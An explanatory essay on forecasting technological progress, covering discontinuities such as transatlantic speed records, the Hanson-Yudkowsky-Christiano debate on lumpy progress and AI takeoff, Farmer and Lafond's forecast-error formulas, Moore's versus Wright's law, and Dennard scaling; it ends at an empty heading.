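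Part of that reduction is built into the mathematics. The simplest hyperbola is y = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is the date at which y becomes infinite. Each doubling of y halves the time remaining until T. If 16 years remain, a sudden 32-fold gain moves the ship to the level expected half a year before T, which is a jump of 15.5 years. Even a million-fold gain would be a jump of less than 16 years. A huge gain can therefore look like a modest jump, because growth to any size is expected before T. That growth did not happen for ships, judging by Grace's impression that their size changed little for some time after T.

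This problem matters for computing because Nagy and colleagues found that information technology has grown faster than exponentially. A hardware advance that looks like a jump from an exponential curve may lie close to a curve whose doubling time is shrinking. It makes sense to test any apparent jump against both curves, and to be wary of it if it stands out from only one.

### How gradual progress produced a jump over the Atlantic

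In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in around 16 hours. Their average speed of 106 knots was about four times the record for a passenger liner. Liners had been getting faster in small steps for about 80 years, and at that rate they would have taken another 351 years to reach 106 knots.

Aircraft had not suddenly become fast. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which was roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If the Flyer had been able to keep that up across the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a jump. (The comparison flatters the aeroplane, because it sets a momentary top speed against an average over thousands of miles.)

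Early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic required a range of about 1,600 miles. For 16 years engineers made aircraft faster, but none of that progress appeared in the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing because no aircraft could complete the trip. When aircraft could fly far enough, all the gains in speed entered the record at once. The airspeed record has no such minimum distance, and AI Impacts found only one jump in it between 1903 and 1976 that exceeded ten years of progress at the previous rate. It came in 1956 and equalled 19 years.

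Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. A ballistic missile gets its speed at the start and coasts most of the way, so it must be fast to go far. Grace calculates that a missile needs about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, a speed hundreds of years ahead of the trend for aircraft. No slower missile could have entered the record first. She adds that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump, because rockets were gaining speed faster than planes and would eventually be fast enough to cross the ocean.

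Before trusting a smooth record, a forecaster should find out what it excludes and how fast the excluded things are improving. Price-performance is safer than most measures because even a slow, expensive computer can be plotted on the chart. A chart limited to the chips used for most AI training is riskier, because a new kind of processor could improve for years without appearing on it, then enter far above the trend line once it had enough memory and software to be useful.

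### Many small advances or a few large ones

Anyone who expects progress to stay smooth also needs some idea of where it comes from. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since the 1990s about whether progress is lumpy, meaning that a few big advances account for a large share of it. They mainly want to know whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the others, but much of their evidence concerns innovation in general.

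Hanson argued in 1998 that if a half-dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as the experts. Reaching that level actually takes years of reading and practice. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, answered with a finding from biology. Orr, who had challenged the view that evolution works through many tiny mutations, found that the sizes of the mutations behind adaptation fit an exponential distribution, in which the largest tenth of the steps supply about a third of the total change. That is more than a believer in tiny steps would expect, though the smaller steps still supply the other two-thirds.

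Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange. Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, Hanson reasoned, this team should have moved far ahead of everyone else. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

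Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had never improved what mattered most, the intelligence of the people using them. He cited human evolution as an example of a small change with an enormous effect. Humans and chimpanzees have brains with the same basic architecture, yet only humans build cities. He thought an AI might likewise need only a few final design changes to become far more capable. He also expected a self-improving AI to "either flatline or blow up", since people would see steady progress only if its returns diminished at just the right rate.

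Hanson thought the key difference between humans and chimpanzees was already known: humans can pass on knowledge that used to die with its owner. He also objected that Yudkowsky had built a theory on a few extreme cases, and preferred economic models that had survived testing on ordinary ones. Yudkowsky answered that those models had only described economies run by unmodified human brains, so they couldn't show what would happen once the researchers ran on faster chips each year.

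The human example is weaker than it first appears. Yudkowsky called it only suggestive, and by his own figures the human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size. Part of the gain may therefore have come from more hardware instead of a better design. Hanson made a similar point about computers in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), where he credited recent successes in AI mostly to the amount of data and computing and only slightly to new architectures.

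### Hanson's citation test

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), Hanson later proposed a way to measure lumpiness. He assumes that bigger advances attract more citations, and cites research on how citations are spread among papers published in the same discipline and year. After dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field, the researchers found that most disciplines follow nearly the same curve. Hanson argues that if machine learning advanced in unusually large lumps, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. He expected that they would not, but he did not carry out the comparison.

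Hanson acknowledged a weakness in the test within days. Researchers may cite a paper according to its rank in the field instead of its absolute size. The most important paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next one or a hundred times better, and every field would show the same curve however lumpy it was. Hanson thought this unlikely, but the near-identical curves fit either explanation. He suggested that data on the value of patents might be more direct evidence.

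Even a normal amount of lumpiness might be enough for a jump. *Lumpiness*, a wiki page on Hanson's use of the term, questions why AI would have to be lumpier than other fields, given that citations are already very unequal in every field. It also describes how small advances alone could cause a jump, if most make little difference until the last one completes something that works. A reader of Hanson's post gave the atomic bomb as an example. Many of the improvements behind it added nothing to explosive yield on their own, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

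So jumps in a record don't reliably show whether innovation is lumpy. Small advances can produce a jump if they cross a threshold, as they did over the Atlantic. A big idea can also leave no visible jump if its first version is poor and takes years to perfect.

### Go programs as evidence

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero showed that Hanson was wrong. This program from the AI company DeepMind used nothing people had learned about the game of Go and still played better than its predecessors. Hanson saw it as a single large event. He compared it to a big earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen. Two large advances in a row would have impressed him more.

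Go players measure differences in strength by the number of stones the weaker player gets as a head start. Computer programs had improved by roughly one stone a year since 1980. DeepMind estimated that the first version of AlphaGo to beat a professional was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier, and one of those stones came from running it on more hardware. By AI Impacts' method, that is a jump of at most one year's progress at the earlier rate. Later versions gained more, partly by using far more computing power. Go programs had mostly improved steadily, though it looked like a sudden leap when they passed the best human players, much as chess programs had done in the 1990s.

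### Christiano's estimate and the replies

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how the AI researcher Paul Christiano has more recently taken up Hanson's side of the argument. Christiano expects progress to be smooth wherever many people are working hard on something valuable, because they will already have found the easy improvements.

He has roughly estimated this for algorithms, where a clever idea might seem most likely to produce a jump. He guessed that on problems people care about, about 10 percent of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps and 90 percent from fairly smooth improvement. He thought the share from jumps would be even smaller for the problems people care about most, and admitted that he didn't know the subject deeply.

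Grace's figure of 16 percent is surprisingly close to Christiano's, given that she measured mostly physical technologies and counted only robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress. Her selection of cases should raise the figure, and her high threshold should lower it. The agreement gives Christiano some support, but neither figure can be used to test the other. Carl Shulman, another researcher in this debate, also cited AI Impacts' data when he sided with Christiano in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He noted that nuclear weapons were an extreme case even among jumps.

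Critics have asked how to decide which fields count as crowded. Many people were working on flight in 1903 if balloons and airships are included, but few were working on powered aeroplanes. After any surprise, one can define the field narrowly around the winning idea and say that hardly anyone had been working on it. Causation may also run the other way, with many people joining a field because it offers plenty of small improvements to make. In that case, hiring more people would speed up progress without making it smoother.

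Another reply is that a 10 percent share could still include the advances that matter most. Investors in horses in the late nineteenth century could have correctly pointed out that new inventions seldom replace an entire industry. Christiano answers that new technologies usually start out worse than the old ones. Cars were slow and unreliable for years before they displaced horses, so an observer who followed both could see that cars were catching up. He accepts that a faster-improving technology often overtakes a slower one, but denies that this usually happens without warning.

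Yudkowsky objects that such lines look smooth in hindsight, when everyone knows which measure to plot. The Atlantic record partly supports him. Airspeed turned out to be the measure that improved smoothly, but a shipping company in 1903 had good reason to follow the speed of liners instead.

### Evidence that would favour each side

A fair test has to fix the measures in advance. Forecasters could choose several that customers already pay to improve, write down the trend for each, and wait. If nearly all the later gains come in steps worth a few months of progress, Hanson and Christiano will have been right about those fields. Several sudden gains worth years of progress, on measures that many well-funded teams were trying to raise, would favour Yudkowsky. Christiano has said he doesn't find it at all plausible that more than 30 percent of progress comes from new approaches leaping past the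 competition, so a higher share would count heavily against him.

Christiano's view predicts that before a technology takes the lead, it will have a visible record of being worse and people will have started investing in it seriously. Technologies that were already far ahead when they first appeared would support Yudkowsky's view, especially if small teams had built them cheaply. Surprise among outsiders would not be enough, because a company that works in secret for several years can make steady progress look sudden.

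The most useful evidence on Hanson's argument about the sources of progress would be a breakdown of the gains. Researchers could take a system that improved a great deal, remove its changes one at a time, and measure how much performance each had contributed. Many small contributions would support Hanson, while one or two that accounted for nearly all the improvement would support Yudkowsky. This method could mislead for a design like the atomic bomb's, because if removing any one of twenty parts makes the design fail, every part looks like the decisive insight.

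## Putting error bars on the date

At a two-year doubling time, a task that needs 1,000 times more computing per dollar is 20 years away. The uncertainty in that date depends on how much the yearly gains vary and whether good years later make up for bad ones. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the forecast error and tested it on the cost records of 53 technologies. For this example, the formula gives a standard error of five to seven years.

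### Two readings of the same chart

Let y be the natural logarithm of computing per dollar. A doubling adds 0.693 to y, so a two-year doubling time means that y rises by 0.347 a year. (Farmer and Lafond use the logarithm of cost, which falls instead of rising, but the mathematics is the same.)

In the first reading of the chart, progress follows a fixed line, and each year's figure lands somewhat above or below it:

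y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Here μ is the yearly growth and e(t) is that year's noise, which has no effect on any other year. In the second reading, progress is a random walk with drift. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, then adds the average growth and a new shock, n(t):

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Suppose a shortage leaves computing per dollar 0.3 natural log units, or 26 percent, below the level that forecasters expected. If progress returns to a fixed trend line the next year, they should expect growth of 91 percent that year instead of the usual 41, and the forecast dates for later milestones don't change. If progress is a random walk, they should still expect 41 percent growth, which means reaching each of those milestones about ten months later than forecast.

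The history of computing has examples that resemble both variation around a fixed trend and a random walk. By 1997, Intel's transistor counts had fallen well behind the trend of doubling every two years, but three years later they had nearly caught up, as we would expect if they varied around a fixed trend. Disk prices were still well off their old trend more than two years after the Thai floods, which looks more like a random walk.

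We can then ask more precisely whether hardware improves steadily or in jumps by asking how large the shocks are and whether anything undoes them. A series that scatters around a fixed line can be predictable decades ahead, even if the scatter is wide. A random walk with the same yearly noise can look just as smooth for a while and still end up far from the forecast.

Most of the records are too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two readings, so Farmer and Lafond compared how well each one forecast. The random walk did better on average, especially over short periods. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had used the fixed line on similar data, partly because they found that its errors were more stable. Solar electricity costs had risen for several years and stood well above the long-run line, so their forecast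 fell sharply in its first year just to return to the line.

### Where the forecast error comes from

A forecast of a random walk adds the average past yearly growth to the latest value for each year ahead. The average of the last m yearly changes is the total change divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last points of the record. A forecaster whose record starts in an unusually good or bad year will therefore misjudge the growth rate.

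The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and τ the number of years ahead. The future brings τ new shocks, each with variance K², and because nothing undoes them their variances add up to K²τ. The estimate of the growth rate is also off, because it is an average of m noisy changes and has a variance of K²/m. That mistake recurs in every year of the forecast, which multiplies it by τ and its variance by τ². The past shocks are independent of the future ones, so the two parts add:

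variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond reach the same expression in their appendix, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses it again. The first part is larger when the forecast horizon, τ, is shorter than the record, m. The two parts are equal when τ = m, and beyond that the part due to the uncertain growth rate is larger.

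The formula assumes K is known, but a forecaster has to estimate that too. Estimating K multiplies the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. This adds about 6 percent to the standard error with 20 changes and 41 percent with five. With three or fewer, the expression gives no usable value. Yearly figures for the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 would supply only two changes, so that record alone can't support an error bar of this kind.

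### The thousand-fold example again

With yearly growth of 0.347, shocks with K = 0.3, 20 years of past data and a forecast 20 years ahead, the variance is 0.09 × (20 + 400/20) = 3.6, so the standard error is 1.9 log units. Computing per dollar could easily be above or below the forecast by a factor of nearly seven. Dividing the standard error by the yearly growth converts it to about 5.5 years either way.

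The forecast ranges from 14.5 to 25.5 years, almost the same range as doubling times of 18 to 30 months would give. Half of the variance comes from future shocks, which more past data can't reduce. Even if the growth rate were known perfectly, the standard error on the date would be 3.9 years.

The fixed line gives much narrower error bars. If yearly figures scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.3, the usual formula for extending a line fitted to 21 points gives a standard error of 0.45 log units after 20 years, which is a factor of about 1.6, or 1.3 years on the date. (If 0.3 were instead the standard deviation of the yearly changes, as it is in the random walk, the error would be only 0.9 years.) Two people could agree on the data, the growth rate and the predicted year, but the one who assumed a random walk would have error bars four times as wide as the one who assumed a fixed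 line.

The predicted year is a median. Under the random walk, there is about a 10 percent chance that computing per dollar will be at the required level in year 14, a 50 percent chance in year 20, and a 90 percent chance in year 29. The range extends further on the late side because later dates leave more time for shocks to accumulate. Anyone who must be fairly sure of having the computing power should plan for a date nine years after the one the doubling argument gives.

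A K of 0.3 is realistic for hardware. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K is 0.24 for the cost of transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. They also found that technologies that improve faster have noisier records, and their fitted line implies a K of about 0.28 for growth of 0.347. But all three hardware costs fell faster than in the example, so errors had less time to build up before a thousand-fold gain. At the rates in their data, and with 20 years of records, a thousand-fold gain would take about 14 years for transistors, with a standard error of 2.3 years, and about 15 years for DRAM, with a standard error of 4.4 years.

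### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at some past date and checking the result against what happened. They started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data existed, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 are chemicals and metals, and only four are hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes.

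"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" based each forecast on just six years of data, or five yearly changes, so that even short records would yield many tests. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The paper divided each error by the noise in that technology's own yearly changes, which put beer and transistors on the same scale. It could then pool the errors and measure how they grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

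The errors grew with the horizon τ roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, in line with the formula, but the mean squared error was about twice what the plain random walk implies. Using longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, made the forecasts more accurate. This is consistent with a reasonably stable rate of progress, because old data would have made the forecasts worse if rates had been changing often. Removing half of the technologies at random hardly changed the pattern.

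The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond included a technology only if its costs had fallen enough over its complete record, which a forecaster halfway through the record could not have known. The 13 technologies they left out include crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. Even with this selection, progress over the longest horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference could easily have been chance, but beyond that there is evidence of a real bias, though from fewer technologies. Such a bias would make long-range dates based on doublings too early.

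### When good years follow good years

The excess error has a plausible cause, which is that shocks tend to continue. A year of unusually fast progress is more likely than not to precede another. This is called autocorrelation, and part of it may come from the data, because yearly averages of a random walk show it automatically. Farmer and Lafond allow for it by letting part of each shock, v, carry over into the next year:

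y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)

If θ is 0, the equation is the plain random walk. If θ is −1, the next year cancels each shock completely, and the equation describes the fixed line. The two readings therefore differ only in the value of θ. If θ is positive, progress strays even further from the fixed line, because a bad year also reduces the next year's growth.

Farmer and Lafond estimated θ for each of 53 technologies. Eight estimates came out at almost exactly 1 or −1, which they took as a sign that the estimation had failed. Of the other 45, 35 were positive. Five of the eight they set aside were at −1, the value a fixed line would imply, but these came from short records, on which such estimates are unreliable. The long hardware records are more informative, with estimates of 0.19 for transistors and 0.14 for DRAM, both far from −1. The estimate for hard disks, which have a shorter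 record, is −0.15.

It isn't clear from the records how large the correction should be. Individual estimates of θ average about 0.25, but the formula matches the errors in the hindcasts only when θ is 0.63. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to get that match, so the good fit is partly a result of their choice, although the single value does match the errors at 20 different horizons. Two years later, Lafond and colleagues used 0.23. In the thousand-fold example, a θ of 0.23 raises the standard error on the date from 5.5 years to 6.5, and a θ of 0.63 raises it to 7.4. With θ at 0.63, the 10 percent date is year 13 and the 90 percent date is about year 35.

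The table gives the standard error on the date, in years, for the same growth, noise and 20 years of data.

| Years ahead | Expected gain | Fixed line | Random walk | Random walk, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6-fold | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 32-fold | 1.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1,000-fold | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 40 | Million-fold | 1.8 | 9.5 | 12.9 |

### Jumps and changes of trend

This model assumes that shocks follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. With K = 0.3, a jump of ten years' progress in a single year would be a shock of more than 11 standard deviations, which should effectively never happen. Other technologies have made such jumps, so we can't use the formula to estimate how likely one is. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence in their forecast errors that extreme shocks were more common than the normal distribution allows. Their simulations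 suggest that such shocks would mostly enlarge the errors of short-range forecasts. But most of their records cover 10 to 40 years and may be too short to include the rare events.

Lasting changes in the rate of progress, which statisticians call structural breaks, are a more common danger. Farmer and Lafond point out several clear examples in their data but don't model them. Their hindcasts run straight across the breaks, so the pooled test includes the resulting errors. The corrected error bars therefore allow for breaks about as often as these technologies had them. A forecaster with a specific reason to expect a break, such as a physical limit, should widen the range or move the date, because the error bars include no extra allowance for it.

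Improvement can also slow even when the trend in each component stays the same. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, separated the cost of wind power into its components. Turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm show no lasting decline. As turbines become a smaller share of the total cost, the total falls more and more slowly towards a floor, which they put at about $35 per megawatt-hour. An error bar computed from the total alone would not reveal this slowdown. A forecast based only on chip prices could miss a similar slowdown if the goal also depends on the price of electricity or buildings.

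### The solar-panel forecast

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, to $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They forecast that the decline would probably continue at the same rate, and gave a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Their equation gives a median price for 2023 of about 30 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent interval from 7 cents to $1.29. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual price that year at 26 cents in 2020 dollars, or roughly 23 cents in 2013 dollars. They used a different data series, so the comparison is approximate. Panels were about a third of a standard error cheaper than the median forecast.

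The central forecast was successful, with an error of less than a third after a decade. The result is a much weaker test of the error bars, since the price could have risen by half and still been inside them. One outcome can't show whether intervals are the right width, and this technology was already known for its steady decline.

In their earlier forecast, Nagy and colleagues expected solar electricity from small systems on homes to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, within a range of 3 to 12. Baumgärtner and Farmer's average across countries was still 9.7 cents in 2022. That average isn't specific to homes, so it doesn't establish how accurate the forecast was, but it suggests that solar electricity may have become cheaper more slowly than the central forecast, even though panels became cheaper faster than the central forecast for panels.

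### Extrapolation against expert judgement

Several newer studies have checked such forecasts against later data. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts for six energy technologies, made in various past years, with the costs observed in 2019. Extrapolation produced ranges that contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and its medians were closer. But every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Farmer and Lafond's long-range hindcasts had the opposite bias, so there is no good case for shifting every date in one direction.

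Meng and colleagues also found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 costs than the models did, but the experts' record gives little support for that extra confidence.

There is less evidence for computing itself. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, Zhang and colleagues fitted an exponential to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014 to forecast the next four years. All the later data fell inside their prediction intervals. But four years is only about two doublings, and even a poor model may do well over so short a period.

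Baumgärtner and Farmer report that forecasts of renewable energy costs made with the 2015 method have typically stayed within their 95 percent intervals. Farmer helped devise the method, so this is not an independent assessment. They also say the large climate and energy models used in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change substantially overestimated future renewable costs, while simple extrapolations did quite well.

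### Moore's law or Wright's law

In all the forecasts above, progress depends on how much time passes. Researchers in this field call this Moore's law when cost falls exponentially with time, whatever the technology. The main alternative is Wright's law, which the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so a year with very little production brings very little progress.

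In a 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues tested six such rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The errors from Moore's law grew faster with time, and the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. A rule based only on the current year's production did worse over short periods. Another rule, which combined Wright's law with a separate time trend, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one rule to another.

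Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, this time treating both laws as random walks. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production. Even so, it forecast only slightly better than Moore's law, and mostly at the longest horizons, where they had few forecasts to compare. Among the hardware technologies, Wright's law leaves slightly less unexplained noise than Moore's for transistors (0.226 against 0.240) but more for hard disks (0.364 against 0.314), and the two are nearly equal for DRAM. In an earlier test, Alberth (2008) found Wright's law vastly superior, but neither of these larger studies did.

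The two laws are hard to tell apart because production has usually grown exponentially. If cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. The cost of solar panels, for example, fell 23 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, which took about 2.2 years. Together these figures imply a fall of about 11.4 percent a year, the same rate found from the price record alone. When Lafond and colleagues forecast solar prices with both laws, assuming that production would keep growing as before, the central forecasts were almost identical, and the error bars from Wright's law were about 5 percent narrower.

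Irregular production could help distinguish the two laws, but cumulative totals smooth out most of the irregularity because each year's output is only part of the total. For DRAM, the yearly growth of production varied with a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with only 0.13 for cumulative production. A fair test needs technologies whose production suddenly surged or collapsed, and Nagy and colleagues had too few. Some production surged during the Second World War. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of that period which found that higher demand lowered prices, as Wright's law implies, but that the two laws had roughly equal predictive power. They regard the choice between the two laws as an open question.

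A forecaster using Wright's law also has to decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, shows that forecasts can differ materially even when they assume the same percentage fall in cost per doubling. It traces the difference to assumptions about how far experience with one design, or in one country, lowers costs in another. A forecaster of AI chips would have to decide whether to count only those chips, all graphics chips, or everything made in the same factories.

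For a forecast over a few years of uninterrupted growth, Moore's law is simpler than Wright's law and nearly as accurate. The choice between them matters more once production growth has to slow. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Solar electricity in 2050 would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible slower growth. At the recent decline of 12 percent a year, that difference is a delay of roughly three to five years.

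## Finding what produces the doublings and what could stop them

Moore's law and Wright's law describe how fast costs fall, but not how engineers keep lowering them. A forecaster needs to know how, because a doubling time lasts only as long as whatever produces it. For example, processor clock speeds doubled every two or three years from the early 1980s and then stalled around 2004, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Before 2004, both trends looked dependable on a logarithmic chart.

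### How S-curves combine into a steady trend

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

T(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

Here K is the ceiling, τ is the date at which performance reaches half of it, and r sets the steepness. Far below the ceiling, growth is almost exactly exponential, so early data can't show where the ceiling is. Performance takes ln(81)/r years to rise from 10 percent of the ceiling to 90 percent.

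Suppose engineers introduce a new technology every nine years, and each has a ceiling ten times higher than the last. The best available technology then improves tenfold every nine years, doubling about every 2.7 years. Over half a century, a logarithmic chart shows five or six rounded steps that stay close to a straight line. The trend continues only if each new technology arrives on time. If one came nine years late, the chart would be flat for about a decade, and the earlier data would contain no sign of the delay.

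Computing has changed technologies several times. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) traces the sequence from the mechanical relays of the 1940s through vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Each change made computing cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient.

A successor can also be worse in some respects. Early integrated circuits used bipolar transistors, which were fast but drew a lot of power. By the late 1970s, cheaper machines used a denser but slower type called NMOS. Both types drew power even when they were only holding a value, and by the early to middle 1980s heat had become a serious design problem. Most designers then moved to CMOS, which was slower than either but drew almost no power except when a circuit's output changed. Even in a busy machine, this happened only about 1 percent of the time. According to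 the National Research Council, the move cut the power for a given computation by a factor of more than 30, although the speed of individual circuits alone would have shown a decline.

Better chips are also of little use if memory can't supply data fast enough, or if sales are too low to pay for the next factory. Computing as a whole keeps doubling only if chips, complete machines and the market all grow exponentially. Optimists reply that at each of these levels, companies have repeatedly switched to a new technology as the old one neared its limit. That record is a good reason to expect more switches, but we can't use it to predict when the next one will happen.

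### Six waves of transistor density

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for S-curves in the density of Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. They measured each year's densest chip in transistors per square millimetre, because a company can put more transistors on a chip simply by making it bigger.

The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in the early years and every 25 months later. Transistor density doubled more slowly, every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. The difference comes from chip area, which doubled every 8.3 years. Larger chips therefore accounted for about a quarter of the later doublings that people credit to Moore's law.

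Exponential growth fitted the density record poorly, even when the rate was allowed to change, and every point after 1999 lay above the line. Two S-curves fitted better and six fitted better still, on a score that penalises extra parameters. In each of the six waves, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Tenfold growth every nine years is a doubling every 33 months, the same as the average rate. But density doubled about every 22 months in the fast part of a wave, and someone who measured only the flat part could easily decide that Moore's law had ended.

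These waves are too small to count as jumps by AI Impacts' standard. Tenfold growth takes nine years at the average rate, so tenfold growth in six years is only three years ahead of the trend.

Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the waves to particular inventions. The first began with the planar transistor and photolithography, the technique of printing circuits with light, and the last may reflect printing with deep-ultraviolet lasers. They also suggest that the pauses occur because companies need time to earn back what they spent on each advance.

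The evidence that progress was uneven is stronger than the evidence for exactly six waves. Six S-curves have 18 adjustable numbers, and they were fitted to at most 55 data points, one per year. The search for waves also looked for a steep rise followed by at least four nearly level years, so the pauses are partly a result of the method. With so few manufacturers in the data, some pauses may reflect Intel's product schedule rather than the limits of what anyone could make.

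Burg and Ausubel also fit one large S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves. It implies one or possibly two more waves before density stops rising. They call this "a speculative leap", and six points are too few to justify more confidence than that. The forecast will be difficult to check because Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes in 2014.

### How roadmaps coordinate the industry

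Different companies make the printing machines, materials and design software for a new generation of chips, and new versions of all three are needed at about the same time. In 1992 the American semiconductor industry began publishing a shared plan, which later became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) and gained sponsors in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) sets targets for the following 15 years. The standard measure of feature size was to fall from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 90 in 2004, 65 in 2007 and so on down to 22 in 2016. Each figure is about 0.7 times the one before, and shrinking both dimensions of a transistor by that factor halves its area, so twice as many fit in the same space.

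The roadmap explicitly addressed what the industry had to develop to stay on Moore's law, so the law was partly a plan that companies worked to fulfil. A shared plan also makes progress steadier. A supplier gains little by finishing years early if the other equipment isn't ready, and may lose its customers by finishing late.

Planning alone can't produce doublings, though. Carmakers couldn't double fuel efficiency every two years just by agreeing to. Chipmakers could plan for doublings because a chip consists of a huge number of nearly identical parts that still work when they are made smaller, and for a long time worked better.

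The roadmap also marked in red the targets that nobody knew how to reach, and the industry called the point where they blocked further progress the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 edition put the wall at 2005. The 2001 edition said it might come as early as 2003, and warned that treating every number as certain to come true "would be a serious mistake".

### Why smaller transistors ran faster

Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes each second. It rose for decades because of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974. If engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor k, the transistor switches k times faster and the power per unit of chip area stays the same.

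The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Capacitance falls by a factor of k and voltage squared by k², so each switch uses 1/k³ as much energy. The same area holds k² times as many transistors, each switching k times as often. That makes k³ times as many switches per second, which exactly cancels the saving, so the area uses the same power as before. With k at about 1.4, each generation gave designers twice as many transistors running 1.4 times faster, with no extra heat.

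The rule depends on lowering the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of k, and power per unit area rises by a factor of k². The table compares the two cases over one generation.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.35 | × 0.7 |
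| Power per unit area | No change | × 2 |

If voltage stayed fixed, the power used by a chip of the same size would rise from 100 watts to 800 watts in three generations. The National Research Council puts the physical limit for air cooling at about 130 watts. Holding the clock speed constant would slow the increase, but power would still rise by 40 percent a generation if all the transistors stayed as active as before.

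Engineers couldn't keep lowering the voltage because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold, but a small current flows even when the voltage is below that threshold. Lowering the supply voltage without slowing the transistor means lowering the threshold too, which makes the leakage much worse. Dennard's 1974 paper had already pointed out that a transistor's behaviour below the threshold does not scale.

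Designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard scaling allowed. In the 1990s, clock speed roughly doubled with each generation. Faster transistors supplied a factor of 1.4, and the rest came mostly from dividing each instruction into smaller steps, as on an assembly line with more stations. The extra speed required more power. Standard test programs ran more than 50 percent faster each year until about 2004, according to the National Research Council, but the chips' power consumption was also growing exponentially.

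### The clock speeds that never arrived

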